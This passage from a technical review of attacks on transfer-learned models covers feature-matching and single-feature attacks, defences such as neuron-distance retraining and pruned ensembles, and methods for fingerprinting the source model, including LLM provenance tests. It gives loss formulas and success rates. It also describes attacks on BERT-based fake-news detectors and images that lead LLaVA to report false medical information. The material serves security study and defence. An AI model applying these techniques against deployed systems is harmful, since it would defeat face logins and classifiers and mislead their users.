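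If an attacker doesn't know $K$, Wang and colleagues suggest searching for it by starting from the deepest layer and working backwards, trying a few pairs of images at each layer and watching whether the success rate rises or falls. An attacker who knows $K$ needs almost no queries. The search requires more, but still few compared with attacks that estimate a gradient. They advise first checking whether the owner retrained only the last layer, which a few queries can reveal, because those models are the most vulnerable. On the face model, guessing two layers too early lowered the success rate very little.

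### Attacking the source model's own classifier

A simpler attack is to make an ordinary adversarial example against the complete source model, including its old classification layer, and send it to the target. Wang and colleagues tried this with Carlini and Wagner's strong white-box attack. The attack had to be untargeted because the two models have different labels. On all four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the examples fooled the target model.

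They think the attack fails because the target model has a new classification layer, which changes the boundary between classes. An ordinary attack pushes an image across a boundary of the source model that no longer exists in the target. If this is right, an attacker who has the correct weights can still fail completely by targeting the classification layer, which the owner always replaces.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. White-box attacks of this kind are designed to find the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the decision boundary, while the feature-matching attack can use its whole perturbation budget. Results on the iris model suggest that this matters. Feature matching fooled it nearly every time, even at the wrong layer, apparently because any noise of that strength makes it misclassify images. The ordinary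 adversarial examples almost never fooled it, so their changes were probably much weaker. A fair test would give both attacks the same perturbation budget.

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) made examples on the source models with three attacks, including FGSM, which always uses its full budget. They report that most success rates fell from almost 100% to about 2%, which makes it less likely that the small size of the changes is the only reason for the failure. Arakelyan and colleagues later found that attacks using only a known backbone transfer well to models with new heads, which also favours attacking features.

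### Retraining the model to change its features

If the attack works because the target model computes the same features as the source model, it should stop working when those features change. Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that also serves as a test of this. It starts from a finished target model, unfreezes all the layers and trains them again on the same data, with an extra condition that pushes the features away from the source model's:

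$$\min\ \text{classification loss} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \big\|\,|W| \circ \big(g_K(x) - s_K(x)\big)\big\|_2 > D_{\text{th}}.$$

Here $s_K$ is the function that the target model's first $K$ layers compute after retraining, and $X_{\text{train}}$ is the owner's training set. For each feature, $|W|$ contains the total size of the weights from it to the next layer, and $\circ$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so differences in influential features count for more. The owner raises the threshold $D_{\text{th}}$ until accuracy drops too much.

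On the face model, this "neuron distance" defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.87%, while the model's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. Training took two hours instead of several minutes. On the iris model, targeted attack success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. The results for traffic signs were similar to those for faces.

This is better evidence about the cause than the comparison of the four tasks, because the images, classes and architecture all stay the same. But Wang and colleagues don't report how well the attack works against a model retrained without the extra condition, so some of the effect may come from unfreezing the layers alone. In either case, the attack became weaker because the target's weights moved away from the source's.

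There is some truth in the objection that targeted examples are fragile and that almost any disturbance would spoil them. In another defence, Wang and colleagues randomly removed pixels from each image before classifying it, and took a majority vote over three tries. With about 40% of the pixels removed, the targeted success rate on faces fell to 30.3%, nearly the same as with retraining, although the model's weights were unchanged. But the retrained model receives the attacker's image intact, so the drop after retraining can only come from the new weights.

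Untargeted success on faces fell only from 100% to 91.45%. The retrained features probably still resembled the source model's enough for the attacker to push an image out of its own class, but not enough to reliably choose its new class. The targeted success rate of 30.87% fits this explanation, since it is about twenty times the rate of a random guess. Noise is a less likely explanation, because the original face model still classified 91.4% of clean images correctly with about 40% of their pixels missing. The defence results therefore support the claim that shared features cause the attack's success, but they also show that an untargeted attack can succeed with much less similarity.

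The loss of accuracy was small compared with that of some later defences. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, the 2024 defence Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%. The attacks and tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough.

### The defence retested, and a stronger one

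Wu and colleagues repeated the attack in 2019 on faces and traffic signs, with the same numbers of frozen layers. Their face model had 83 people instead of 65 because they kept 18 celebrities whom the 2018 study had excluded for appearing in the source model's training data. Their success rates against undefended models are nearly identical to those from 2018, which makes the original result more credible.

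They also retested both earlier defences and compared them with their own, an ensemble of pruned networks:

| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Faces: targeted | Faces: untargeted | Signs: accuracy | Signs: targeted | Signs: untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Removing pixels | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
| Neuron distance | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
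| Pruned ensemble | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The neuron distance defence did somewhat better than in 2018 but had the same weakness against untargeted attacks. Wu and colleagues add that it can be hard to apply when the owner has little training data, because it retrains the whole network. This is a practical problem because a lack of data is a common reason for freezing layers.

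Their own defence builds many small classifiers from the source model, each of which separates only two of the classes. Before training each one, they prune it by removing the connections that respond least to pictures of its two classes. This makes its features differ from those of the source model and the other small classifiers. The ordinary target model first labels each incoming image. The system then randomly picks five small classifiers that compare this label with another class, and rejects the image if any of them disagrees. With 83 people there are 3,403 possible pairs, but the classifiers share most of their weights, so the whole system needs only about 3% more memory. Classifying an image takes about four times as long, roughly 2.1 seconds instead of 0.5 on a single processor core.

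The ensemble is the only defence in the table that stops most untargeted attacks. This is likely because an untargeted attack on a single model only has to produce any wrong class, while against the ensemble the altered image must also get past five networks with different features.

Those figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the ensemble. When Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method but not how heavily each network had been pruned, targeted success on faces rose to 10.1% and untargeted success to 40.0%. With full access to the pruned networks, the figures were 26.2% and 80.1%. That untargeted rate is about the same as for the neuron distance defence, although there the attacker had only the source model.

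## Attacks that know the feature extractor but nothing about the new task

Feature matching needs a sample of the class to imitate, but an attacker who had a good sample of an authorised user's face or voice could often just present that sample to the recognition system. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) therefore drops the requirement. Its attacker has the public source model, but no samples from the target classes, no list of those classes and no access to the scores. The attacker learns only whether the system accepts an input.

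### Turning up a single feature

If the owner retrained only the last layer, the target model gives each class $k$ a score, or logit, $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}a_j + b_k$, where $a_j$ is the value of feature $j$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

A photograph of a face activates many features at once, but the formula also applies to an input that gives one feature a large value and all the others zero. Ignoring the constants $b_k$, each logit is then that value times the class's weight for the feature, so the class with the largest weight gets the highest probability. With two classes whose weights are 0.8 and 0.3, a feature value of 10 gives logits of 8 and 3. The first class then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3%. A feature value of 20 raises this to about 99.995%.

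The attacker doesn't know the weights, so can't predict which class the model will choose. But with a large enough feature value, almost any difference between the weights gives one class high confidence. Rezaei and Liu aim for a value of 1,000, at which a difference of 0.005 has the same effect as the difference of 0.5 in the example.

To make such an input for feature $i$, they start from a blank image and change it by gradient descent, for up to 50,000 steps, to reduce

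$$L = (g(x)_i - 1000)^2 + 0.01\sum_{j \neq i}\max(g(x)_j,\,0)^2,$$

where $g$ is the feature extractor. The second term ignores negative features because the network sets them to zero anyway. The calculation uses only the source model, so an attacker can prepare one input per feature (4,096 for VGG-Face) and reuse the set against every target model built from that network.

### Results on faces and speech

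Rezaei and Liu retrained the last layer of VGG-Face to recognise between 5 and 20 people, with the same number of training pictures for each. They also retrained a network trained on spoken digits to recognise spoken commands. They counted an input as successful if the model gave any class at least 95% or 99% confidence. They also counted how many inputs the attacker had to try before every class had come up with more than 99% confidence.

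| Task | Classes | Model accuracy | Success at 95% | Success at 99% | Attempts to reach all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5 | 99.12% | 91.68% | 87.82% | 48 |
| Faces | 10 | 98.43% | 88.87% | 83.07% | 150 |
| Faces | 15 | 97.16% | 87.79% | 82.05% | 323 |
| Faces | 20 | 96.87% | 87.17% | 79.16% | 413 |
| Speech | 5 | 97.38% | 100.00% | 98.21% | 37 |
| Speech | 10 | 93.30% | 95.80% | 93.75% | 114 |
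| Speech | 15 | 85.72% | 92.22% | 84.17% | 812 |

An attacker who can get in as anyone will usually succeed on the first try, so limiting attempts gives little protection. Getting in as a particular person is much harder. If every successful input were equally likely to be recognized as any of the 20 people, about 90 attempts would be enough to reach them all, but reaching them all took 413. When the number of pictures per person varied, from 39 to 530 (for George W. Bush), it took 2,836. People with more training pictures had slightly larger weights, so inputs were recognized as them more often.

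Some of the success at 99% confidence is not due to the attack, because a five-person model also accepted 12.6% of photographs of strangers. An owner can reduce these false acceptances by adding a "reject" class trained on other people's faces. This lowered the rate for strangers to zero, but the model still accepted 78.24% of the crafted inputs. The strictest version had the most effect on the attack, lowering that rate to 41.4%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to 87.72%. ZOO, a query-based attack that estimates gradients from the target's scores, reached a 76.12% success rate against the model without a reject class, but needed about a million queries.

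Adding new trained layers after the extractor gives little protection. The share of inputs that succeeded at 99% confidence fell only from 87.82% with one new layer to 85.67% with three. The argument about a linear head doesn't strictly apply to three layers, but a similar one does. If a head uses only ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying a very large input by ten multiplies the logits by roughly ten, however many layers there are. The gap between the classes therefore still grows with the feature. The extra layers have more effect on which class the model predicts. The average number of attempts needed to reach all five people rose from 48 to 257, though this varied widely between models.

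### Inputs that need not look like anything

Unlike a small-perturbation attack, this attack has no budget $\varepsilon$, and the finished input need not resemble a natural image. An unnatural image would not fool a person who checks the pictures, but it may be good enough for an unattended login. In a test on one model, starting from a face instead of a blank image barely changed the success rate (99.19% against 98.37%). These rates aren't comparable with those for feature matching, where the altered picture must still look like the original and the attacker chooses the class.

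The attack's unnatural inputs also make it easy to detect. For ordinary face images, the largest feature value averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22. Rezaei and Liu report that success fell to 0.0007% when they lowered the target feature value from 1,000 to 50, and was only 0.27% at 200. (With at most 4,096 inputs per model, 0.0007% only makes sense as an average over many models. The numbers may also be fractions printed with a stray percent sign, in which case success at 200 was 27%.) Under the two-class formula, 99% confidence requires a weight difference of about 0.09 at a feature value of 50, but less than 0.005 at 1,000. The attack probably fails at 50 because the retrained weights are too close together.

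They also tried replacing softmax with a classifier that models how each class's features are distributed. It rejected every crafted input but accepted 7.38% of random faces. Checking for extreme values looks more practical, though it may reject some real users.

Raising a single feature can also work with small pixel changes if the attacker only wants a wrong answer. Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to compute one perturbation that raises a randomly chosen feature. They added it to aerial pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. A ResNet50 with a retrained last layer fell from 94.48% to 20.91% accuracy on 21 types of land use, and to 14.35% when the perturbation raised 12 related features together. The best target was about ten standard deviations above the feature's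 usual value. Aiming for enormous values did not help, probably because the limit on pixel changes puts them out of reach. They did not report a comparison with random noise of the same strength, so it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from the choice of feature.

### Distances in place of a head

Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, keep the small budget and ask how much an attacker loses by not having the classification head. They first replace the head with distances. For each class $k$, the attacker averages the feature vectors of its labelled images to get a centroid $\mu_k$, and then uses

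$$d_k(x) = \|g(x) - \mu_k\|_2$$

as the logit for that class. These logits are the wrong way round for a classifier, since the class whose centroid is farthest away gets the largest one. This suits the attacker, who can minimise the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{d_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{d_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

The loss falls as the image moves away from its own class's centroid and towards the others. (The printed formula has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the accompanying text describes minimising the loss, which is the direction that harms the classifier.)

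The experiment used CIFAR-10, with one ResNet18 as the surrogate and others as targets. At a budget of 8/255, the centroid attack reduced the targets' accuracy to 10.57%, about chance level. Ordinary PGD, using the surrogate's own head, reduced it to 11.01%. At smaller budgets, the two attacks' results were also within about 2.5 percentage points of each other. So the head adds almost nothing if the attacker has good features and labelled examples.

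But an attacker with labelled examples of the target classes already knows a lot about the task. The examples also seem to make up for not having the target's exact extractor. In the same tests, perturbations made on a ResNet18 reduced a MobileNetV2, which has a different design, to 26.35% accuracy. The centroid attack is therefore evidence about the value of knowing the head, but much weaker evidence about what someone could do with only a downloaded extractor.

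### Borrowing labels from ImageNet

The second attack in *Headless Horseman* doesn't use labelled examples. The attacker doesn't know the target's classes, or even how many there are, so uses the source model's ImageNet classes instead. The attacker runs the clean image through the source model, including its original head, and ranks the 1,000 ImageNet classes by score. PGD then pushes the image towards a class at a chosen position in the ranking. The class doesn't have to make sense for the picture, as long as moving towards it changes features that the target model also uses.

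Classes near the top of the ranking worked better than unlikely ones. Abdelkader and colleagues think this suggests that the features easiest to change in the source model are also the easiest to change in the target, although the two models learned from different data.

The target model in their test had frozen ImageNet layers and a new last layer for CIFAR-10, whose small images they enlarged to fit. Its error on clean images was 22.10%. The attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 80 PGD steps, raised the error to 66.19%. Random Gaussian noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so noise alone could produce about half of the attack's 44-percentage-point increase.

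This noise comparison could be somewhat unfair to the attack. If "the same magnitude" means noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, the noise changed about a third of the pixel values by more than the attack is allowed to. Either way, a classifier that loses 22 points of accuracy under random noise is easy to attack, so the rise in error is weak evidence about more robust models.

It is also unclear which network the experiment attacked. In the description of the experiment, the target model is a ResNet50, but the attack used "the same pre-trained ResNet18 feature extractor". The target is a ResNet18 in the abstract, so one of the names is probably a slip and the attacker most likely had the right extractor. If the two networks were different, the result would be about transfer between architectures, and the stated assumption that the attacker knows the extractor would be wrong.

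The result also seems to conflict with tests by Wang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, in which attacks on the source model's classifier rarely fooled the target. The label-blind attack uses that classifier too, yet it beats random noise by about 22 points. The target's fragility doesn't fully explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that 80 steps towards another class carry the image well past the old classifier's boundary.

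An attack that knows nothing about the new task does not need the encoder's original classification head. AdvEncoder, the attack from *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, alters an image's fine texture and pushes its features away from their original values. At a budget of 10/255, its single perturbation fooled target models built on six ImageNet encoders 53% to 62% of the time. An older method that computed its perturbation with a classification head for the encoder's original training data fooled them 42% to 49% of the time.

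### The same assumption in text classifiers

Language models are vulnerable in a similar way. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked classifiers built on the public models GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed vector, and BERT, which represents a whole passage. Their attacker knows the public model and can also query the target for its probabilities, so it has more information than the attackers above.

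To attack a classifier that uses GloVe word vectors, the attacker first queries it with 1,000 common words, one at a time, and records how strongly each word indicates a class. The attacker then trains a small model on GloVe vectors to predict scores for the rest of the vocabulary. To change a text's label, the attacker replaces high-scoring words, up to 20% of the text, with near neighbours in GloVe that indicate the other class. This changed the label of about 95% of film reviews and 80% of news articles in a fake-news detection test. The replacements don't always keep the meaning. In one review, a "terrible plot" became an "unspeakable assassination".

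This attack turned 89.3% of real articles into "fake" when the target fine-tuned the GloVe vectors, compared with 75.3% when it kept them frozen. The attacker's small model became less accurate after fine-tuning, as the assumption of shared vectors predicts. But the fine-tuned classifier also relied more on single words, and the attack exploits that reliance more than it exploits the shared vectors. Adding up the fine-tuned classifier's word scores gave the correct label for 97.4% of articles, compared with 85.8% for the frozen version.

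The attack on BERT depends more directly on the extractor. The attacker adds sentences from a genuine news report to a fake one to move BERT's representation of the fake article closer to that of the genuine one. This cut the share of fake articles the target detected from 100% to 61%. The owner had retrained BERT at a very low learning rate, so its output should have stayed close to the public model's. Pal and Tople say that retraining BERT more strongly makes this attack difficult, but in their test doing so also cut the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 70%.

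### When the extractor changes or is unknown

In their 2019 survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, Rezaei and Liu write that the main assumption behind attacks on transfer learning is that the attacker knows the source model and that the target's feature extractor does not differ significantly from it. The second condition is weaker than requiring frozen layers, since light retraining can leave the features nearly unchanged.

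When Rezaei and Liu retrained more layers of the face model, fewer crafted inputs succeeded and the attacker needed more attempts. They still considered the attack effective and concluded that retraining more layers is not a good defence. But their retraining sets were small and the models lost accuracy as more layers changed, so the experiment doesn't test the attack against an owner with enough data to retrain the network well.

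Feature matching was even less sensitive to fine-tuning in one recent test. Lei and colleagues attacked models whose encoders the owner had fine-tuned together with the new head. Targeted success averaged over 99% for five of the six encoders and 84.26% for the sixth. They explain that a pre-trained encoder is already close to convergence and changes very little. But the encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with the new task, STL10, so the features needed little change. A less similar task would be a harder test. The tuning method probably matters too. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found that a vision transformer's features stay closer to the original when the owner uses parameter-efficient tuning, which trains only a small number of weights.

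Attacks weaken further when the attacker has the wrong extractor. The single-feature attack then has no clear basis, since feature 17 of one network has no particular relation to feature 17 of another, and Rezaei and Liu did not test it with the wrong source model. The closest evidence comes from the aerial pictures, where Bai and colleagues cut the ResNet50 classifier to 20.91% accuracy with a perturbation made on the same ResNet50. The classifier kept 45.68% accuracy when they made the perturbation on a ResNet18, and 81.21% when they made it on VGG11, an older and quite different design. All three networks had learned from ImageNet, so the attacker still had the right pre-training data.

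## Finding out which pre-trained model a black box was built from

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the source model. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, the attacker may still be able to identify it from the target model's outputs. Wang and colleagues described a way to do this in the same 2018 paper as their feature-matching attack, and later methods need less information from the target. But all of these methods choose from a list of candidates, so they still rely on the weaker assumption that the source model is on the list.

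### An image with no features

The 2018 method is meant for target models whose owner retrained only the last layer. Such a model's scores for an image $x$ are weighted sums of the image's features $g(x)$ plus one constant per class, the bias: $z(x) = W g(x) + b$. For each candidate source model, the attacker makes an image whose features are all as close to zero as possible. The calculation is the same as in the feature-matching attack, with zeros in place of the guide image's features. If the target model contains the candidate's feature extractor, $Wg(x)$ is close to zero and the scores are close to $b$, whatever the owner's training did to $W$.

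This helps because the biases are nearly equal, so the model gives every class about the same probability. An image made for the wrong candidate produces ordinary features in the target model, which then gives some classes higher probabilities than others.

Wang and colleagues measured how uneven the output is with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For $n$ probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1, it is

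$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|p_i - p_j|.$$

It is 0 when all classes are equally likely and $1 - 1/n$ when one class has all the probability. With 17 classes, the maximum is about 0.941.

They tested seven target models, each built from a different source. Two were the face and iris models from their other experiments, and the other five recognised 17 types of flower. When they set the features to zero inside the models, the coefficient was below 0.011 for every model, while ordinary test images gave values between 0.648 and 0.999. They then made ten fingerprint images per candidate and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right source and at least 0.443 for a wrong one, so a threshold of 0.1 separated them.

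The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights. The coefficient was below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one. Knowing only the architecture would not be enough for an attacker who needs to copy features exactly.

The method failed on the traffic sign and flower models from the earlier experiments because their owners had retrained more than the last layer. This changed the layers that compute the features, so the coefficient was always above 0.839, even for the right source.

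A high coefficient for every candidate could therefore mean either that the source is missing from the list or that the owner retrained more layers. Wang and colleagues point out that feature matching works less well in both cases, so the attacker can move on to an easier target. Moving on only helps an attacker who does not need to fool a particular system.

### Models built from public tutorials

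Wang and colleagues then combined the two steps. They built target models by following tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit and PyTorch, identified each source with fingerprint images, and ran the feature-matching attack. These are the results with every layer frozen except the last:

| Tutorial | Source model | New task | Gini coefficient for the right source | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success |
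|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 types of flower | 0.061 | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit | VGG16 | 102 types of flower | 0.0045 | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | 0.004 | 0.001 | 88.0% |

The researchers built all these models themselves, and trained the Google one on their own computer instead of in Google's cloud. For ethical reasons, they did not attack any customer's model, and they told the three companies about their findings before publishing. The results are good evidence that someone who followed the instructions would get a vulnerable model, but they don't show how many products in use were vulnerable.

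The Microsoft result is also less typical than the other two. Microsoft's tutorial recommended fine-tuning all of ResNet18, but the researchers switched to a different source model and froze its layers. Google's tutorial froze the layers by default, and its sample code had no setting for changing this or the source model. PyTorch's 88.0% is not comparable with targeted success among 102 classes, because with only two classes any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted.

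Finding the source model was easy here because each service offered so few pre-trained models. PyTorch, for example, hosted six for image classification. An attacker who knew which service a company used could test all of that service's models with a few dozen queries.

### Pairs of images that should get the same label

Computing the Gini coefficient requires the target model's probabilities, which a service may hide. The attack in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) needs only the top label.

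For each candidate extractor $g$, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph and computes a second image with nearly the same features. The search starts from plain grey and has no perturbation budget. Because the second image doesn't have to look like anything, its features can get much closer to the photograph's. The attacker then sends both images to the target model. If the target uses $g$, its head receives nearly the same features for both images and should give them the same label. If it uses another extractor, the two images usually have quite different features. The attacker repeats this with many pairs and chooses the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If that share is below a threshold, set to 30% for tasks with five or more classes, the attacker concludes that the target uses none of the candidates.

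Chen and colleagues used seven candidates, including two versions of AlexNet trained by different organisations. They built 126 target models from these, using six tasks and three different heads for each candidate, and kept the extractors frozen. The photographs came from a public collection unrelated to the target models' training data.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct source | Answers that pass a stricter test |
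|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% | 0 of 126 |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% | 0 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% | 32 of 126 |
| 20 | 280 | 97.62% | 97 of 126 |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 125 of 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 126 of 126 |

The stricter test deals with accidental matches. A model that gave every image the same label would match on every pair for every candidate, and some real models nearly do this on images they can't recognise. One digit classifier built from VGG19 gave matching labels to 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. Chen and colleagues therefore ignore matches on the most common label and count the rest. If a classifier's labels had nothing to do with the images, any label other than its most frequent one would appear with probability at most 1/2. The chance of $m$ matches on such labels is then at most $(1/2)^m$, so seven matches bring it below 1%.

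Every answer that passed this test was right, even when the attacker had no photographs and used random noise instead. But with noise and 100 pairs per candidate, only 41 of the 126 answers passed, because the target models tended to give all noise images the same label.

The number of classes also matters. Pairs made for VGG19 matched on only 4% to 13% of tries when the target was a 100-class model built from VGG16, a closely related network, but on 66% to 86% of tries when the target only had to tell dogs from cats. Each answer from a two-class model gives little information, so the attacker needs more pairs to be sure.

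### A missing source or changed layers

In the main experiment, the right source was always on the list, so the method only had to pick the best candidate. Chen and colleagues also tested 18 target models built from GoogLeNet, which was not a candidate, and 36 models trained from scratch. The method correctly answered "none" for 13 of the 18 and 31 of the 36. It wrongly named a source for the rest, which gives error rates of 28% and 14%. These rates are a better guide to how well the method would work in an attack on an unfamiliar system than the main experiment's perfect score.

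The main experiment also assumed that the attacker knew how many layers the owner had copied. When the owner left out the last block of layers and the attacker had to search for the right depth, the method still identified all 126 sources. When the owner left out the last two blocks, it identified 83. Matching early layers produces a second image that looks much like the photograph. Almost any model would give both images the same label, so a shared label is poor evidence of the source.

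Accuracy generally fell further as fine-tuning changed more blocks, though the method was less fragile than the zero-feature image. ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 were harder to recognise after tuning than AlexNet or the VGG networks. Chen and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation is the cause, because it rescales features using averages that training updates to fit the new data. When they tuned four or five blocks, they used a learning rate a hundred times lower, and accuracy rose again for some source models. As with feature matching, the distance the weights move seems to matter as well as the number of layers trained.

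### Candidates that are only available through an API

Both methods use the candidates' weights to compute gradients. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) do without the weights in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, so a candidate can be a commercial service that returns only feature vectors. They estimate the gradient from about a million queries to each candidate, for roughly $100. The finished images can then be used cheaply against any number of targets.

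The method identified the encoder in 16 of 18 classifiers, one for each pairing of six frozen encoders with three tasks. It named no encoder for the other two. When the correct encoder was removed from the list of candidates for the six CIFAR-10 classifiers, the method named a wrong encoder for one of them.

Some of the 16 successes rest on little evidence. The method names a candidate if its matching score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all candidates' scores. If one of six candidates matches on a single image and the others match on none, its score is 2.04 standard deviations above the average, the highest value possible with six candidates. This happened with one food classifier, where the right encoder matched on one image out of 50. Two other food classifiers gave two and three matches.

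Fu and colleagues also identified the image encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, from a list of seven similar encoders. They then used it to make pictures that look like harmless mosaics but cause LLaVA to report false medical information. As in the tutorial tests, they started without knowing the source model and ended with a working attack.

They argue that the list of candidates can stay short because most developers use encoders from a few well-known companies. This is plausible for image encoders, but their experiments don't test it, since they never used more than seven candidates.

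### Longer lists on model hubs

Much of the recent work on tracing a model's origin concerns language models on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. Publishers can state which base model they used, but this is optional and nothing verifies it (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*).

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to a target and to a set of base models, and count how often each base model predicts the same next token as the target. They name the most similar base model as the source only if its lead over all the others is statistically significant. On benchmarks with over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the sources they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

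Their two benchmarks give a rough idea of how a longer list of base models affects the results. With 10 base models and 1,000 prompts, 99% of the sources the method named were right, and it found 86% of the relationships. With 57 base models, those figures fell to 94% and 68%. The second benchmark also has smaller models and less reliable records of which model came from which, so the longer list may not explain the whole drop.

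An incomplete list of candidate base models hurt the results more. When Nikolić and colleagues compared each target with only four randomly chosen base models, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which includes specialised models for medicine and programming. A programming model resembles other programming models whether or not it descends from them, so if the list contains only one, that one looks like the source.

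Mismatched prompt formats also make detection harder. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) found that four earlier methods did little better than chance when they queried the source with plain text and the target through a chat format. Their method uses multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently answers wrongly, and that unrelated models seldom get wrong in the same way. Among 56 public models, it detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The best earlier methods detected 19.4% at the same error rate. When the formats match, the older method of Nikolić and colleagues ranks pairs about as well.

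Larger hubs have probably made identification harder, even though the methods have improved. An error rate of 1% would produce about 100 false matches among 10,000 unrelated models. For image classifiers, the pair method also needs new queries for each candidate. At 50 pairs each, 57 candidates would take 5,700 queries instead of 700. Many models on a hub are also derived from one another, so the attacker may have to choose between a model and a near-identical derivative. Identification is much easier if the owner chose one of a few popular models, and an attacker can deal with some false matches by trying the attack with each remaining candidate.

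### Tracing misuse of a released model

The same methods can help a company that suspects someone of breaking its licence, for example by fine-tuning its model and claiming to have trained a new one from scratch. The company's task is easier than the attacker's because it starts with one suspected source. In that setting, Nikolić and colleagues found that nearly all the relationships their test reported were real. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) treats comparing outputs in this way as a first step, before a closer examination that uses the weights.

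A licence dispute may also depend on which model came first, and similarity alone can't show this. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training text, and that models later derived from it inherit some of this increase. They picked the right parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% by chance in a family of seven. But they needed the probabilities the models assign to given texts, every model in the family, and examples of the models' training data.

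For classifiers, a common older test compares the labels that two models give to inputs near a decision boundary. It doesn't work when the new model has different classes. In *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead measure how far inputs are from the boundaries, with an indirect version for models with different tasks. They report 97% accuracy.

For image generators, *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* compares a suspect model's pictures with those from a pool of base models to find its likely parent. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026), a network trained only to tell 27 generators apart grouped together seven of the eight in the Flux family. One of them, HiDream, reuses Flux's autoencoder, the part that turns compressed data into a picture. Models can therefore be grouped together because they share one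 component, even if they weren't built from the same base model.

Another defensive use is to find products built on a source model with a known flaw. Chen and colleagues tried to tell whether a target model was built from a clean network or one with a hidden backdoor. They identified the right source for 19 of 27 backdoored targets and 15 of 27 clean ones. The sources are hard to tell apart because each backdoored network was a fine-tuned copy of a clean one.

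Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using their scores as the only basis for an accusation, since a false accusation can cause legal and reputational harm. Like Nikolić and colleagues, they also assume that the suspect does not try to hide the model's origin. The neuron-distance defence hides the origin of image classifiers. With this defence, the right source gave a Gini coefficient above 0.98, and the pair method identified 7 of 21 sources correctly, down from all 21.

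## When every layer is fine-tuned but the architecture is known

Knowing the source model helps an attacker only if the source's weaknesses survive fine-tuning, and they sometimes do even when the owner retrains every layer. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested target models with no frozen layers and found that some were still very easy to fool. However, feature matching had only 1.1% targeted success on the flower model, which was also fully fine-tuned.

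The attacker knows the target's architecture and something about how its training began, but sends it no queries before the attack. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate with FGSM, a one-step gradient method, and submits it to the target. The surrogate and the target have the same architecture in every test, and the main comparison is between different starting weights.

### Three ways to train the two models

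- From scratch: both models start from random weights. The attacker trains one on one dataset and the owner trains the other on a different dataset, so they share only the architecture and the list of classes.
- Fine-tuned: the owner starts from the attacker's finished model and retrains all its layers on new data.
- Common ancestor: the attacker and the owner both start from a third model, and each fine-tunes a separate copy.

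The fine-tuned set-up applies when an attacker publishes a useful model and waits for others to build on it, a risk Zhang and colleagues point out, or when an owner downloads a model that already does nearly the same job. The common-ancestor set-up is closer to ordinary practice, where the public model does a different task and both the owner and the attacker have to adapt it.

Most of the experiments use a five-layer convolutional network and images of the digits 0 to 9. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The three datasets have the same ten classes, so a model trained on one can supply a loss, and therefore a gradient, for images from another.

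### Borrowing a dataset with the right labels

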